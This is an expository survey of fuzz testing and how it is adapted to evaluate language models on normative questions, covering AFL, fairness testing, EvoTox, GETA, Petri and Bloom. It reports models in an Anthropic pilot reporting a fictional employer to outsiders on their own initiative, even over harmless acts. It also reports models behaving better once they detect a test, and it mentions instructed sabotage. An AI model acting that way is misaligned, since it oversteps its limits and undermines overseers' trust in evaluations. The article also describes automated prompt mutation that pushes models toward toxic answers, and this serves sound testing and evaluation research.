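# Automated generation of test inputs for evaluating language model behaviour on normative questions

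## Fuzz testing and normative questions

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds faults in software by running a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. The method dates from the late 1980s and is now routine. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products. More recently, researchers have applied the method to language models. Some look for answers that break a moral norm, a written rule of conduct or a standard of equal treatment. Such answers are much harder to recognise than a crash.

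### The fuzzing loop

The idea for fuzz testing came when a researcher logged on to his workstation from home during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the telephone line, and they crashed programs that he had assumed were reliable. To reproduce the effect deliberately, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz that outputs a stream of random characters. They fed the stream to 88 utilities, including editors and compilers, on seven versions of Unix. Between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the system. One command shell crashed on the five characters !o%8f because it copied them into an error message, and the printing routine then treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number that had not been supplied.

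Miller and his co-authors counted only crashes and hangs as faults. A program that ended normally passed the test, whatever it had printed.

Purely random input seldom gets far into a program that expects a structured file. An image viewer rejects a random string at the first byte, and the code behind that check never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers deal with this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. The best known is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Zalewski (2014) announced in *(kind of) new tool*, a message to a security mailing list. Later that year, in the blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), he ran AFL on djpeg, a small utility that reads JPEG images. The loop went like this:

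1. Choose a seed, a starting input from which the fuzzer makes further ones. Zalewski supplied a single text file containing the word "hello".
2. Mutate the seed. A mutation is a controlled change that yields a new input: AFL flips bits, overwrites bytes, deletes or duplicates blocks and splices two files together.
3. Run the program on the new input.
4. Check for a fault. The rule or procedure that decides what counts as one is the oracle, and AFL's oracle is simply whether the program crashed or ran out of time.
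5. Record which code ran. AFL inserts small probes into the program beforehand, and these log the branches that each run takes.
6. If the input reached new code, keep it as another seed. Return to the first step.

AFL had no information about image formats, and at first djpeg rejected every file AFL gave it. When AFL happened to set the first byte to the hexadecimal value FF, djpeg still rejected the file, but a slightly different stretch of its code had run, so AFL kept the file. Mutating that file soon produced D8 as the second byte, and every JPEG begins with FF D8. After about six hours and several hundred million runs on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, which was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

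The fuzzer AFL relies on detecting partial progress. Zalewski points out that it gets stuck where a program compares the input with a long password in a single step, because AFL then can't distinguish a nearly correct guess from one that is far off.

The old method and the new one are both still in use. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) applied the original random tools and AFL++, a successor to AFL, to two versions of ten Linux utilities, one written by people and one written by AI agents from the manual. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions. AFL++ was more effective, but random input also caught failures that AFL++ missed. To arrive at the count of 24, the researchers replayed and inspected apparent hangs by hand, because some were programs waiting for more input or slowly working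 through a huge file. They then traced each failure to a bug at a particular line of code and merged the inputs that had triggered the same bug.

### Three kinds of normative question

A normative question asks what someone ought to do, or whether something is permissible or fair. An example is whether a pharmacist should refuse a particular sale, as opposed to when the pharmacy closes, which is a question of fact. Researchers test language models on normative questions in three ways, which differ in what a tester can compare the answer with.

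The most direct way to test a model on a normative question is to ask for a moral verdict. A tester might ask whether a father does wrong by reading his teenage son's messages because he suspects the boy is taking drugs. Thoughtful people disagree about the case and no document settles it, so a single answer, whether yes, no or something in between, will rarely show that anything has gone wrong.

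A tester can instead check whether a model follows a specification, a written statement of how it should behave, when doing so is inconvenient. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the role of a tutor who must protect academic integrity, then presents a student who has an assignment due in an hour and wants the answers. The tutor complies with the specification by offering hints and guiding questions, and clearly breaches it by handing over the complete solution. Nobody in the conversation has to raise a moral question, and the test checks only whether the model keeps to the rule, not whether tutors ought to work this way.

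The remaining kind of test checks whether a program treats like cases alike. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a bank's program that uses an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested sum to decide whether to grant a loan. If two applications differ only in race, the decisions should match. Comparing the two outputs serves as the oracle, so the tester needs no view on who deserves a loan. This test is stricter than comparing approval rates. Suppose the program lends to a random 30 percent of one racial group and to the 30 percent of another group who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would have received a different decision if only their race had been different.

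Automated testing for equal treatment began with programs much simpler than language models. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that generates test inputs automatically, and ran it on 20 decision programs, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of these 12 still discriminated, in the worst case on 98 percent of the inputs in some part of the range. Themis samples at random, which can be a slow way to find discriminatory inputs. A later tool, Aequitas, introduced guided search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), Aequitas first explores at random and then searches near the discriminatory inputs it has found, on the hypothesis that such inputs lie close together. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes the same procedure in fuzzing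 terms, with discriminatory inputs as the seeds and changes to unprotected attributes as the mutations. In 2020 CheckList brought this style of testing to language-processing software, using sentence templates whose slots a program fills in. The first fuzzers for language models followed in 2023 and tested whether a model keeps declining the requests it is supposed to decline.

### From programs to language models

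When the loop is applied to a language model, the model under test is called the target model, and the text a tester sends it is the prompt. A company that builds a product on a model usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's text. The tutor's rules would go there. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge early and end with different advice. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, note that some variation can persist even when the software always takes the most probable token, because of hardware and implementation details. A judge is a language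 model instructed to read an answer and score it.

With these pieces every part of the loop has some counterpart:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A sample file | A question, or a situation such as a student asking a tutor for help |
| Mutation | Flipped bits, spliced blocks | A rewording, a changed detail, a more insistent user |
| Run | The program processes the file | The target model answers a prompt or holds a conversation |
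| Oracle | Crash or hang | A comparison of answers, or a judge's score |
| Record | Branches of code that ran | Items exercised on a list that the testers drew up |
| Keep as a new seed | Inputs that reached new code | Inputs that reached a new item or drew a worse answer |

The two columns of the table match less closely than they appear to, most plainly for the oracle. An operating system can report a crash without anyone reading the output, but a language model that gives appalling advice does so in fluent prose and then stops normally, which is a pass under the 1989 rule. Fuzzing can look for failures other than crashes, however. Manès and colleagues define the oracle as any program that determines whether a run has violated a stated policy, and Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, allow for whatever misbehaviour an oracle is built to detect. An oracle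 can therefore use a moral or behavioural standard, but somebody has to supply the standard and a way of applying it. Software testers have long called the lack of a dependable check on outputs the oracle problem. Ghate and colleagues use a judge that grades every reply against every rule as a clear breach, a partial violation or full adherence. Judges make mistakes, and a search that keeps whatever the judge marks down will collect those mistakes along with the real violations.

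Fuzz testing's coverage record, which shows what code each run executed, has no natural equivalent for normative questions. The image decoder djpeg has code that handles colour tables, and a tester can check whether a run reached it. A language model has no separate code for promises or privacy, and it runs essentially the same program on a question about euthanasia as on one about a parking fine. A log of executed code would therefore not reveal which moral issue a prompt had raised. Testers have to write their own list of things to exercise and measure coverage against that. RoleFUZZER uses a grid of 64 cells, which pairs 16 combinations of user behaviour with each of four rules.

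The search also gets less feedback from failed inputs. AFL could keep the file that began with FF although djpeg had rejected it like all the others. If a tutor model declines to do the homework of two different students, the replies may not show which student came closer to getting the answers. A judge that can give a middle grade restores a little of this feedback. Violations also can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Shafique and colleagues could establish that two inputs had triggered the same bug, but when two prompts draw similar bad answers, it is often a matter of opinion whether they expose the same weakness.

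Random sampling causes a different problem, because a model's answers can vary even when a change to the input has no effect. AFL++'s documentation, *The afl-fuzz approach*, describes a stability score, which is 100 percent for a program that always behaves the same way on the same input, as most programs do. When the score falls far enough, AFL++ has difficulty telling the real effects of a mutation from "phantom" ones. This difficulty is normal with language models. Suppose a model calls an action permissible in 80 percent of its answers, and does so equally often under two wordings of the question. A tester who takes one answer to each wording will see them disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), although the change of wording had no effect. The tester can address this by repeating each question, but that multiplies the number of queries. For example, *Specification-Based Testing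 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that derives tests from the safety claims in the public documentation of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and reports the share of apparent counterexamples that held up under human checking and repeated runs.

Ordinary fuzzing gives the least guidance on mutation. A crash on a corrupted image file is a bug even if the file is meaningless, but answers to a normative question and its mutated version can be usefully compared only if the mutation kept the question's meaning or changed it in a way the tester intended. If a woman breaks a promise to her brother in order to attend a party, changing "party" to "funeral" makes it a different moral case, so a different answer is not a fault. But Zheng and colleagues point out that language models can also react to edits that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or a change of formatting,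 and testers want to catch those reactions. Telling the two kinds of edit apart requires a view about which facts are morally relevant, so some normative judgement goes into the test before the model has answered anything. The same is true of the loan example, where Galhotra and colleagues do not treat every difference in output as wrong and let the people running the test choose which characteristics should make no difference.

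Strange inputs are also less useful here than in other fuzz testing. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing by its use of inputs from outside a program's expected range. Such inputs would suit the tutor poorly, because the failures that matter are ones a real student could cause. Ghate and colleagues therefore require their simulated users to stay plausible, and have a separate model check each turn before the target model receives it.

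Each run also takes more resources when the target is a language model. The AFL++ developers prefer more than 500 runs a second, and the search that produced a small grey picture took several hundred million runs. A full RoleFUZZER campaign consists of 240 conversations of eight turns each. Brute force is not an option at that scale, so the results depend heavily on which seeds the testers start from and how they change them.

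## How test inputs are generated and the search is steered

A tester with a budget of a few hundred conversations can produce the inputs in three ways. A program can fill in a template, a program or a language model can mutate a seed, or a language model can write a new scenario and perhaps act it out. We can compare them using one everyday dilemma. Anna has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. On Friday a friend invites her to a party at the same time, and Anna asks the target model whether she can tell her brother she is ill. Suppose the specification forbids encouraging users to deceive their families, so an answer endorsing the excuse is a violation.

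### Templates, mutations and written scenarios

Anna's question might become the template "[Name] promised to help [relative] [task] on Saturday but would rather [alternative]. Can [name] claim to be ill?" A program can fill the slots from lists of 10 names, 6 relatives, 5 tasks and 8 alternatives to write 10 × 6 × 5 × 8 = 2,400 questions, and a ninth alternative adds another 300.

Published test sets grow in the same way. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) generated 3,000 sentences from 15 templates with slots for personal characteristics, then modified those sentences to bring the total to 37,000. It lists eight characteristics, including religion, ethnicity and marital status, with three to five values each. A sentence with a slot for all eight would have 120,000 versions.

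The advantage of a template is control. If "Anna" becomes "Ahmed" and the answer changes, the tester knows that nothing else in the question was different. But the large counts overstate the variety. BBQ, a hand-built test of social bias, has 58,492 questions, and each of its templates yields about 175 of them on average, as Jiang, Yi and colleagues note in *Raising the Bar* (2025), so it covers about 330 distinct situations. Anna's 2,400 questions all describe the same situation, and a model that handles it well may still help a user lie to his parents about money. Slots can also combine into nonsense, such as a promise to help a newborn nephew repair a roof. Running only some of the cases can reduce the variety further. Srinivasan and Abdel used the first 7,000 of their 37,000, and if the program wrote the cases out one template after another, those would come from about three of the 15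 templates.

Mutation starts from a finished question. The tester writes Anna's case, and a program or a model rewords it, swaps the party for a concert, makes Anna more insistent, or adds that her brother has cancelled on her twice. Mutation can change the tone, the background and the order of the facts, which a template fixes in advance. GenFair mutates the sentences its templates produce. It can intensify a characteristic ("financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship"), negate it, replace it with another of the same type, or push it to an extreme.

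A mutation can easily change more than the tester intended. In GenFair's worked example, a young Asian woman who is a beginner engineer in severe financial hardship wants career guidance. The paired question should differ in one attribute, but it describes a young Asian man who is a senior engineer in financial hardship, which changes the seniority and the severity of the hardship as well as the sex. Beginners and senior engineers should get different advice, so a difference between the two answers would not be evidence of sexism. Srinivasan and Abdel count a fault when the tone of the two answers doesn't match, and they report a fault detection rate of 0.73 on GPT-4, against 0.54 for a purely template-based method. Pairs like this one could account for part of that difference.

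Small shifts also add up when a program mutates its own mutations. Anna's question may start with the party and, ten rounds later, concern a forged sick note for her employer, which is a different issue and probably falls under a different rule. Gentler mutations limit this drift, but they keep the whole test close to an arbitrarily chosen seed.

A language model can write scenarios without a fixed sentence or a fixed starting point. A tester who asks for twenty situations in which a user wants a false excuse to get out of a family commitment might receive one about a son who would rather not fly home for a birthday and another about a grandmother who is tired of babysitting. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) adds some structure to such requests. It has a model write prompts for the 420 combinations of 14 safety topics, 6 writing styles (such as slang and role-play) and 5 persuasion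 techniques. If that is too many, 84 prompts are enough to pair every topic with every style, every topic with every technique, and every style with every technique at least once.

The generator in ASTRAL can also browse the news, because fixed test sets go out of date. Ugarte and colleagues found only one mention of fentanyl in a dataset with 839 drug-related entries. With the same number of inputs, their tool drew nearly twice as many unsafe answers as existing datasets. That comparison slightly favours the tool, since its generator works from 20 example prompts per topic that had all drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, whereas a fixed dataset contains whatever its compilers included.

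When a model writes the scenarios, researchers can lose control over what it produces. The model may misinterpret the request. For example, when ASTRAL's generator was meant to write unsafe prompts, it produced a request for ways to discipline a child *without* physical or emotional abuse. The model may also keep repeating a few situations, or write in a way that no user would.

A model can also act out the scenario. It plays Anna, responds to the target, and tries a second argument when the first one fails, much as RoleFUZZER's simulated students do. This can test behaviour that single questions can't, such as giving way under pressure. However, it makes target models harder to compare, because no two of them have quite the same conversation.

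### Guided search and EvoTox

All of this can run without feedback. The tester makes the inputs, sends them off and counts the violations. Guided search needs feedback, and a judge that gives only a yes or no provides very little. A score between 0 and 1 can distinguish a flat no to Anna from "it's your decision, but he may find out", and the search can build on the weaker answer. Some testers use both. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a search guided by a continuous judge score, with a yes-or-no score applied to the results afterwards.

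EvoTox is a simple example of such a search. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, designed it to test how far rephrasing can push a model towards toxic answers, meaning rude, disrespectful or hateful ones. The loop has one parent prompt at a time:

1. Take a question from HarmfulQA, a dataset of about 1,900 questions on risky subjects, as the parent.
2. Have a second language model, the prompt generator, rephrase the parent five times. Each rephrasing aims at a different type of toxic answer: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or toxic in general.
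3. Send the five mutants to the target model, each in a fresh conversation.
4. Score the answers with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It gives six scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as insult and threat, and EvoTox uses the highest.
5. Make the best mutant the new parent if it scores at least as high as the old one. Otherwise keep the old parent. Return to step 2.

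In Anna's case, with a judge in place of Perspective, a round might produce one mutant in which she mentions her brother's own cancellations. The target's answer is slightly more sympathetic to the excuse, so this version becomes the parent, and the next five mutants all mention his cancellations.

Corbo and colleagues ran the loop for ten generations, or 50 tests, and repeated each session 100 times. The targets were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they tested the same models with random questions from HarmfulQA, two fixed sets of harmful requests, a collection of published jailbreak prompts (prompts people designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and AutoDAN, a program that generates such prompts automatically. They recorded the highest toxicity score each method reached.

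Every version of EvoTox beat every alternative on every target, except that the researchers could not run AutoDAN on DeepSeek-V3. The effect size was always above 0.9, which means that a random EvoTox session would score higher than a random session of another method more than nine times in ten. However, the comparison partly favoured EvoTox, because it was the only method that optimised the score the researchers used to rank them. AutoDAN tries to make a model comply, and it did provoke the fewest refusals, but compliant answers need not be rude.

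Giving the prompt generator the parent prompt's score made no significant difference to typical results. But combining this with a rule that halves any score above 0.35 reached the highest peak in 54 percent of cases, against 9 percent for the basic version. The rule reduces the advantage of a prompt on a plateau so that the search tries elsewhere. Giving the generator its last five attempts generally made results worse, perhaps because the longer instructions interfered with its task. A generator without safety training worked better than using the target model as the generator. The extra computing time was modest, at 22 to 35 percent, because most of the time is spent waiting for the target's answers, which any method needs.

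To check that the search had not just collected the classifier's mistakes, Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6 and answers to the evolved prompts 4.5. The raters agreed only moderately with one another and all came from Western Europe, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to classifier errors. The ratings do not measure how far the prompts had drifted from the original questions. A generator told to aim for racist answers can turn a question about network security into a request for something the original never mentioned, and a toxic answer to that request is weak evidence of how the model treats the original question. In a separate survey, 81 people found the evolved prompts slightly less fluent than the dataset's questions and more fluent than the jailbreak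 prompts.

Because it works from a single parent, EvoTox also tends to explore similar prompts. Later systems keep a population of prompts instead. *ToxSearch* (2025) evolves many at once and can cross two of them to make a third. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) presents its successor, which groups similar prompts into "species" and considers these groups when picking parents, so that one successful phrasing doesn't crowd out the rest. The successor also multiplies a prompt's score by 0.85 if the target refused, which it detects from the length of the reply and a list of 78 typical phrases. Variety matters more to a tester of normative behaviour than a few hundredths of a toxicity score, because fifty versions of Anna's grievance count as only one finding.

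### GETA: questions of the right difficulty

Guided search can also look for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for a particular model, instead of questions that draw the worst answer. Jiang and colleagues built GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of vAlues) to do this when measuring how well a model conforms to human values. The method is meant to address a problem with fixed tests that they call the evaluation chronoeffect. Over time, a published test leaks into the training data of new models, and models also improve until nearly all of them pass. Both effects make models look better than they are. For example, successive versions of GPT appear less and less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, an older dataset, but GPT-3.5 gave many more harmful answers on newer datasets.

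Psychologists face the same difficulty with exams, and GETA borrows their solution, item response theory. An item is a test question. The theory assigns each examinee an ability a, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination c. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. As ability rises above difficulty, p approaches 1, and it does so faster when c is larger. In GETA, the examinees are language models, a "correct" answer is one that accords with the value under test, and the ability a represents the model's value conformity.

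An item is useful to the extent that its outcome depends on the examinee's ability. The theory measures this with Fisher information:

information = c²p(1 − p)

For a model with a = 0 and items with c = 1.5, an item of difficulty b = 0 has p = 0.5 and information 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. An easy item with b = −2 has p = 0.95 and information of only 2.25 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. The tester could nearly have predicted the answer, so five or six easy items provide only as much information as one well-matched item. An item with b = 2 is just as uninformative, because the model nearly always fails it. If every model tells Anna not to lie, her question is of little use for ranking them, even if it is a good question.

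Computerised adaptive testing, which some admissions exams use, applies this by choosing the most informative remaining item after each answer. It needs a stock of items whose difficulty the testers already know, and a fixed stock can leak or become too easy. GETA therefore writes new items to order. It has three trained components:

- The value estimator takes a model's answers so far, with the difficulty and discrimination of each item, and estimates a.
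- The item parameter estimator takes all the models' answers to one item and estimates its b and c.
- The item generator, a version of the language model Llama 3 8B, takes values of b and c and writes an item to match.

Jiang and colleagues trained the two estimators and the generator together on 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets, split equally among social bias, ethics and toxicity. The training objective rewards estimates that make the recorded answers probable, and rewards the generator for assigning high probability to each item's text given its b and c. It also penalises estimates that are far from a standard bell curve. Both estimators use variational inference, which produces a mean and a variance instead of the single best value that older methods compute, and works better with few examinees.

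A test then begins with 50 existing items of medium difficulty, which give a first estimate of a. Information is greatest when b equals a, so GETA sets the target difficulty to the current estimate and the target c to a fairly high value, and the generator produces 100 items. All eight models under test answer each item four times, and the item parameter estimator estimates each item's actual difficulty from their answers. The ten items closest to the target are added to the record and used to update the estimate of a. This process runs for ten rounds.

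GETA also uses items that miss the target difficulty to train the generator. If the target is 2.5 and the generator produces an item of difficulty 1.2, GETA stores that item with its true difficulty. Once 640 items with errors above 0.5 have accumulated, GETA trains the generator further on them. The generator can then learn to write items harder than any in the original datasets, which were its only training data at the start.

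The final estimate uses about 150 items per model, which Jiang and colleagues present as efficient. But the loop collects 256,000 answers for one type of value, because it runs for ten rounds, each with 100 new items for each of eight models and eight sets of four answers per item.

The eight models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Mistral models, two Llama 2 models and Orca 2, all from 2023 or early 2024. Some of the results differ sharply from those of a static test, meaning the share of the fixed items on which the model gave no bad answer. The scores in this table run from 0 for the worst of the eight to 1 for the best:

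| Model | Bias, static | Bias, GETA | Ethics, static | Ethics, GETA | Toxicity, static | Toxicity, GETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The small Llama model goes from last to first on bias. The bias items ask the model to choose, for instance, between "black" and "white" to complete an unpleasant sentence, and the only acceptable answer is to decline. Jiang and colleagues found that the small model made a choice in about 40 percent of its answers and the large one in 81 percent, possibly because the large model follows instructions more faithfully. This makes the large model's score worse, though it is debatable whether it shows that the model is more prejudiced.

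To decide which ranking to trust, the researchers correlated each method's scores with three references: public safety leaderboards, newly generated items, and newer datasets in unfamiliar formats. On social bias, GETA's correlation with the leaderboards was 0.95, compared with 0.30 for the static test and 0.41 for adaptive testing from a fixed stock of items. These correlations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 presumably means no relationship. The leaderboards are the best evidence here. The newly generated items favour GETA because its own generator wrote them, although other models then paraphrased them. All of the correlations are based on only eight models.

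Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Averaged over the references, the full version scored 0.875, a version whose generator never retrains scored 0.868, and a version with a fixed stock of items instead of a generator scored 0.859. The generator and its retraining, the two features that give GETA its name, therefore add less than 0.02 together, and on the newer datasets the version without a generator did better than the full one. The variational estimates matter far more, since removing them lowered the score to 0.488. That is below the 0.759 for plain adaptive testing, which has neither a generator nor retraining, so generating items to match a target difficulty apparently does harm when the difficulty estimates are wrong.

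The ethics scores have a further weakness, because a trained classifier decides which answers are right. On questions of commonsense morality, it was 89 percent accurate on ordinary test items and 66 percent on a deliberately hard set. Suppose it wrongly approves of Anna's excuse. Models that condemn the lie then fail the item, and if most of them condemn it, the item looks very difficult. GETA would then give such items to the highest-scoring models. One item in a published run asks which virtue or vice a masked man shows by not caring whom he killed. GPT-3.5 replied "Malevolent" once and "Vice" three times, after which its estimated conformity fell from 1.41 to 0.81. If those replies contributed to the fall, it reflects how the model worded its answers and has little to do with its values.

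*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a question generator trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer a question's predicted difficulty is to the target. Using predicted difficulty saves compute because no model has to answer the rejected drafts, but the method then depends on accurate predictions. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls current methods for combining item response theory with automatic item generation "often too complex for practical use".

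### Petri and Bloom: from a description to a scenario

Since late 2025, testers have increasingly used AI agents to build entire scenarios. One such tool is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October of that year. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a paragraph in ordinary language about a situation to explore. For Anna, it might ask for a user who is planning her weekend, mentions the promise in passing and then wants help inventing a convincing illness. A language model called the auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt for the target, conducts the conversation and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target declines, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge scores each finished transcript, and researchers read the worst ones. The current version comes with more than 170 seed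 instructions and 38 scoring dimensions, and allows up to 30 turns per conversation, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

Anthropic's pilot applied 111 seed instructions to 14 models. In one scenario, the auditor gave target models routine office work at a fictional company, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files, and several models tried to report the company to outsiders. The researchers then mutated the scenario by varying one factor at a time. Models reported more often when the system prompt gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. Some also tried to report the company when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than weighing harm. The harmless versions make this finding convincing, because the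 original scenario alone could not have separated the two explanations.

An agent that improvises can produce implausible scenarios, and a target that detects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves for realism and requests a rewrite of any implausible move before it reaches the target. Together with more carefully written seed instructions, this reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47 percent. However, the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave among mundane material, and some targets never detected it. A low violation score can therefore mean either that the target behaved well or that it missed the opportunity, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which. A third version has an add-on that runs the target with its real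 system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has since passed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a behaviour, such as "the model helps a user deceive a relative", then generates situations and tests the target model in them. It does this in four stages. In the understanding stage, an agent reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour comes about and why it matters. In the ideation stage, it writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt and an example of what a violation might look like. For this behaviour, the scenarios could include Anna's move and a hidden loan. In the rollout stage, an agent plays the user and any tools until the target shows the behaviour or the turns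 run out. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom then reports the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage when instructed and agreement with a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The true rates of these behaviours are unknown, so they validated the tool indirectly, by secretly instructing models to display ten unusual traits, such as flattery or defending the interests of objects. Bloom could tell these models from unaltered ones for nine of the traits. On the tenth, self-promotion, the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with the researchers' own on 40 transcripts, but the researchers had refined the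 judge's instructions while looking at Opus 4.1's mistakes.

The choice of generator had a large effect. When asked for politically charged questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The results also depended on which model played the user. A model secretly instructed to become ever more cheerful scored about 6 points above the unaltered one when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only 1 point above it when GPT-5 did. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned altered part of the self-preference ranking of four Claude models, though Sonnet 4.5 almost always had the lowest rate. Gupta and colleagues advise citing the full configuration with any Bloom result. They also concede that Bloom is poorly suited to changing exactly one word between two cases, and that a template is better for this.

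### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri first, "for exploration", and then Bloom, "for measurement". The distinction applies to every method here, because the more successful a search is at finding violations, the less its output resembles ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure models with two attack generators from 2023. Both generators collected prompts until they had 150 that worked, and all eight models scored close to zero on the resulting sets, so the prompts were no help in ranking them.

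Anna's dilemma shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that in 2 percent of real conversations about excuses, the user mentions that the relative has let her down before. The target endorses the lie in half of those conversations and in no others, so its violation rate in real use is 1 percent. A guided search first sends 100 prompts typical of real use and finds one violation. It spends its remaining 400 tests on mutations of that prompt, all of which keep the grievance, and 200 of them produce violations. The search has then found 201 violations in 500 tests, a rate of about 40 percent.

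Now suppose that users mention a grievance in 20 percent of conversations, which makes the violation rate in use 10 percent. The same search finds 10 violations among the first 100 prompts and 200 among the next 400. That is 42 percent of all 500 prompts, only two points higher than before, although people receive bad advice ten times as often.

Selection inflates results even when the mutations have no effect. If every wording of a question has a 10 percent chance of drawing a bad answer, at least one of five mutants will draw one 41 percent of the time, and a session of 50 tests will almost certainly produce one. Corbo and colleagues gave random search the same budget as EvoTox, which matters because a high maximum could otherwise have come from the number of attempts alone.

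Written scenarios have the same problem, even without an evolutionary loop. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly provoke a given behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". The scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same set. Bloom's elicitation rate is closer to a frequency, but it is measured on scenarios that a model wrote to provoke the behaviour, with a simulated user who keeps trying until it appears. Bloom can also build a set of 50 conversations from ten scenarios plus four variants of each, which provides less information than 50 independent conversations.

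To estimate the violation rate in real use, a tester also has to know how common each kind of conversation is. In the first version of the example, separate samples would show violations in 50 percent of conversations with a grievance and none of those without. Since 2 percent of conversations include a grievance, the overall rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0% = 1 percent. The search helps because a tester who had never found the grievance would not have known to sample those conversations separately. The 2 percent figure has to come from records of real conversations, which usually only the company running the service can see.

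## Written rules and disagreement between models as grounds for a violation

In Anna's example, answers that encouraged users to deceive their families were violations because the specification forbade such encouragement. Without that rule, a search could still have collected hundreds of answers about the excuse, but nobody could have said how many were faulty.

This is the oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that for many systems, the only way to know whether an output is right is to do the system's work again, by hand or by some other expensive means. Normative questions add a difficulty that extra work does not remove. An accountant can check a program's tax calculation by redoing it, but two thoughtful people can consider Anna's promise at length and still disagree, without either having made a mistake that the other can point to.

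A tester therefore has to choose an authority. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a testing method state which authority settles disagreements. For normative questions, the obvious candidates are a written specification and the majority view of human raters. A tester can also start without an authority by checking one model's answers against each other or by looking for disagreement between several models' answers to the same question.

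### Written specifications

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives every rule a level of authority. Platform-level rules, such as the one against giving instructions for chemical weapons, bind everyone. User-level defaults apply until a user, or the developer who built the product, explicitly changes them. Even a hint can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. If two platform-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Many rules come with sample questions and replies, and OpenAI labels the replies as compliant or as violations.

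*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits OpenAI's specification into 197 separately testable rules and Anthropic's into 205. A tester doesn't have to defend these rules, because the companies chose them. *SpecEval* uses the developer's own model as the judge, on the principle that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as that judge interprets them. A company can hardly claim that its own model is biased against it, though the judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

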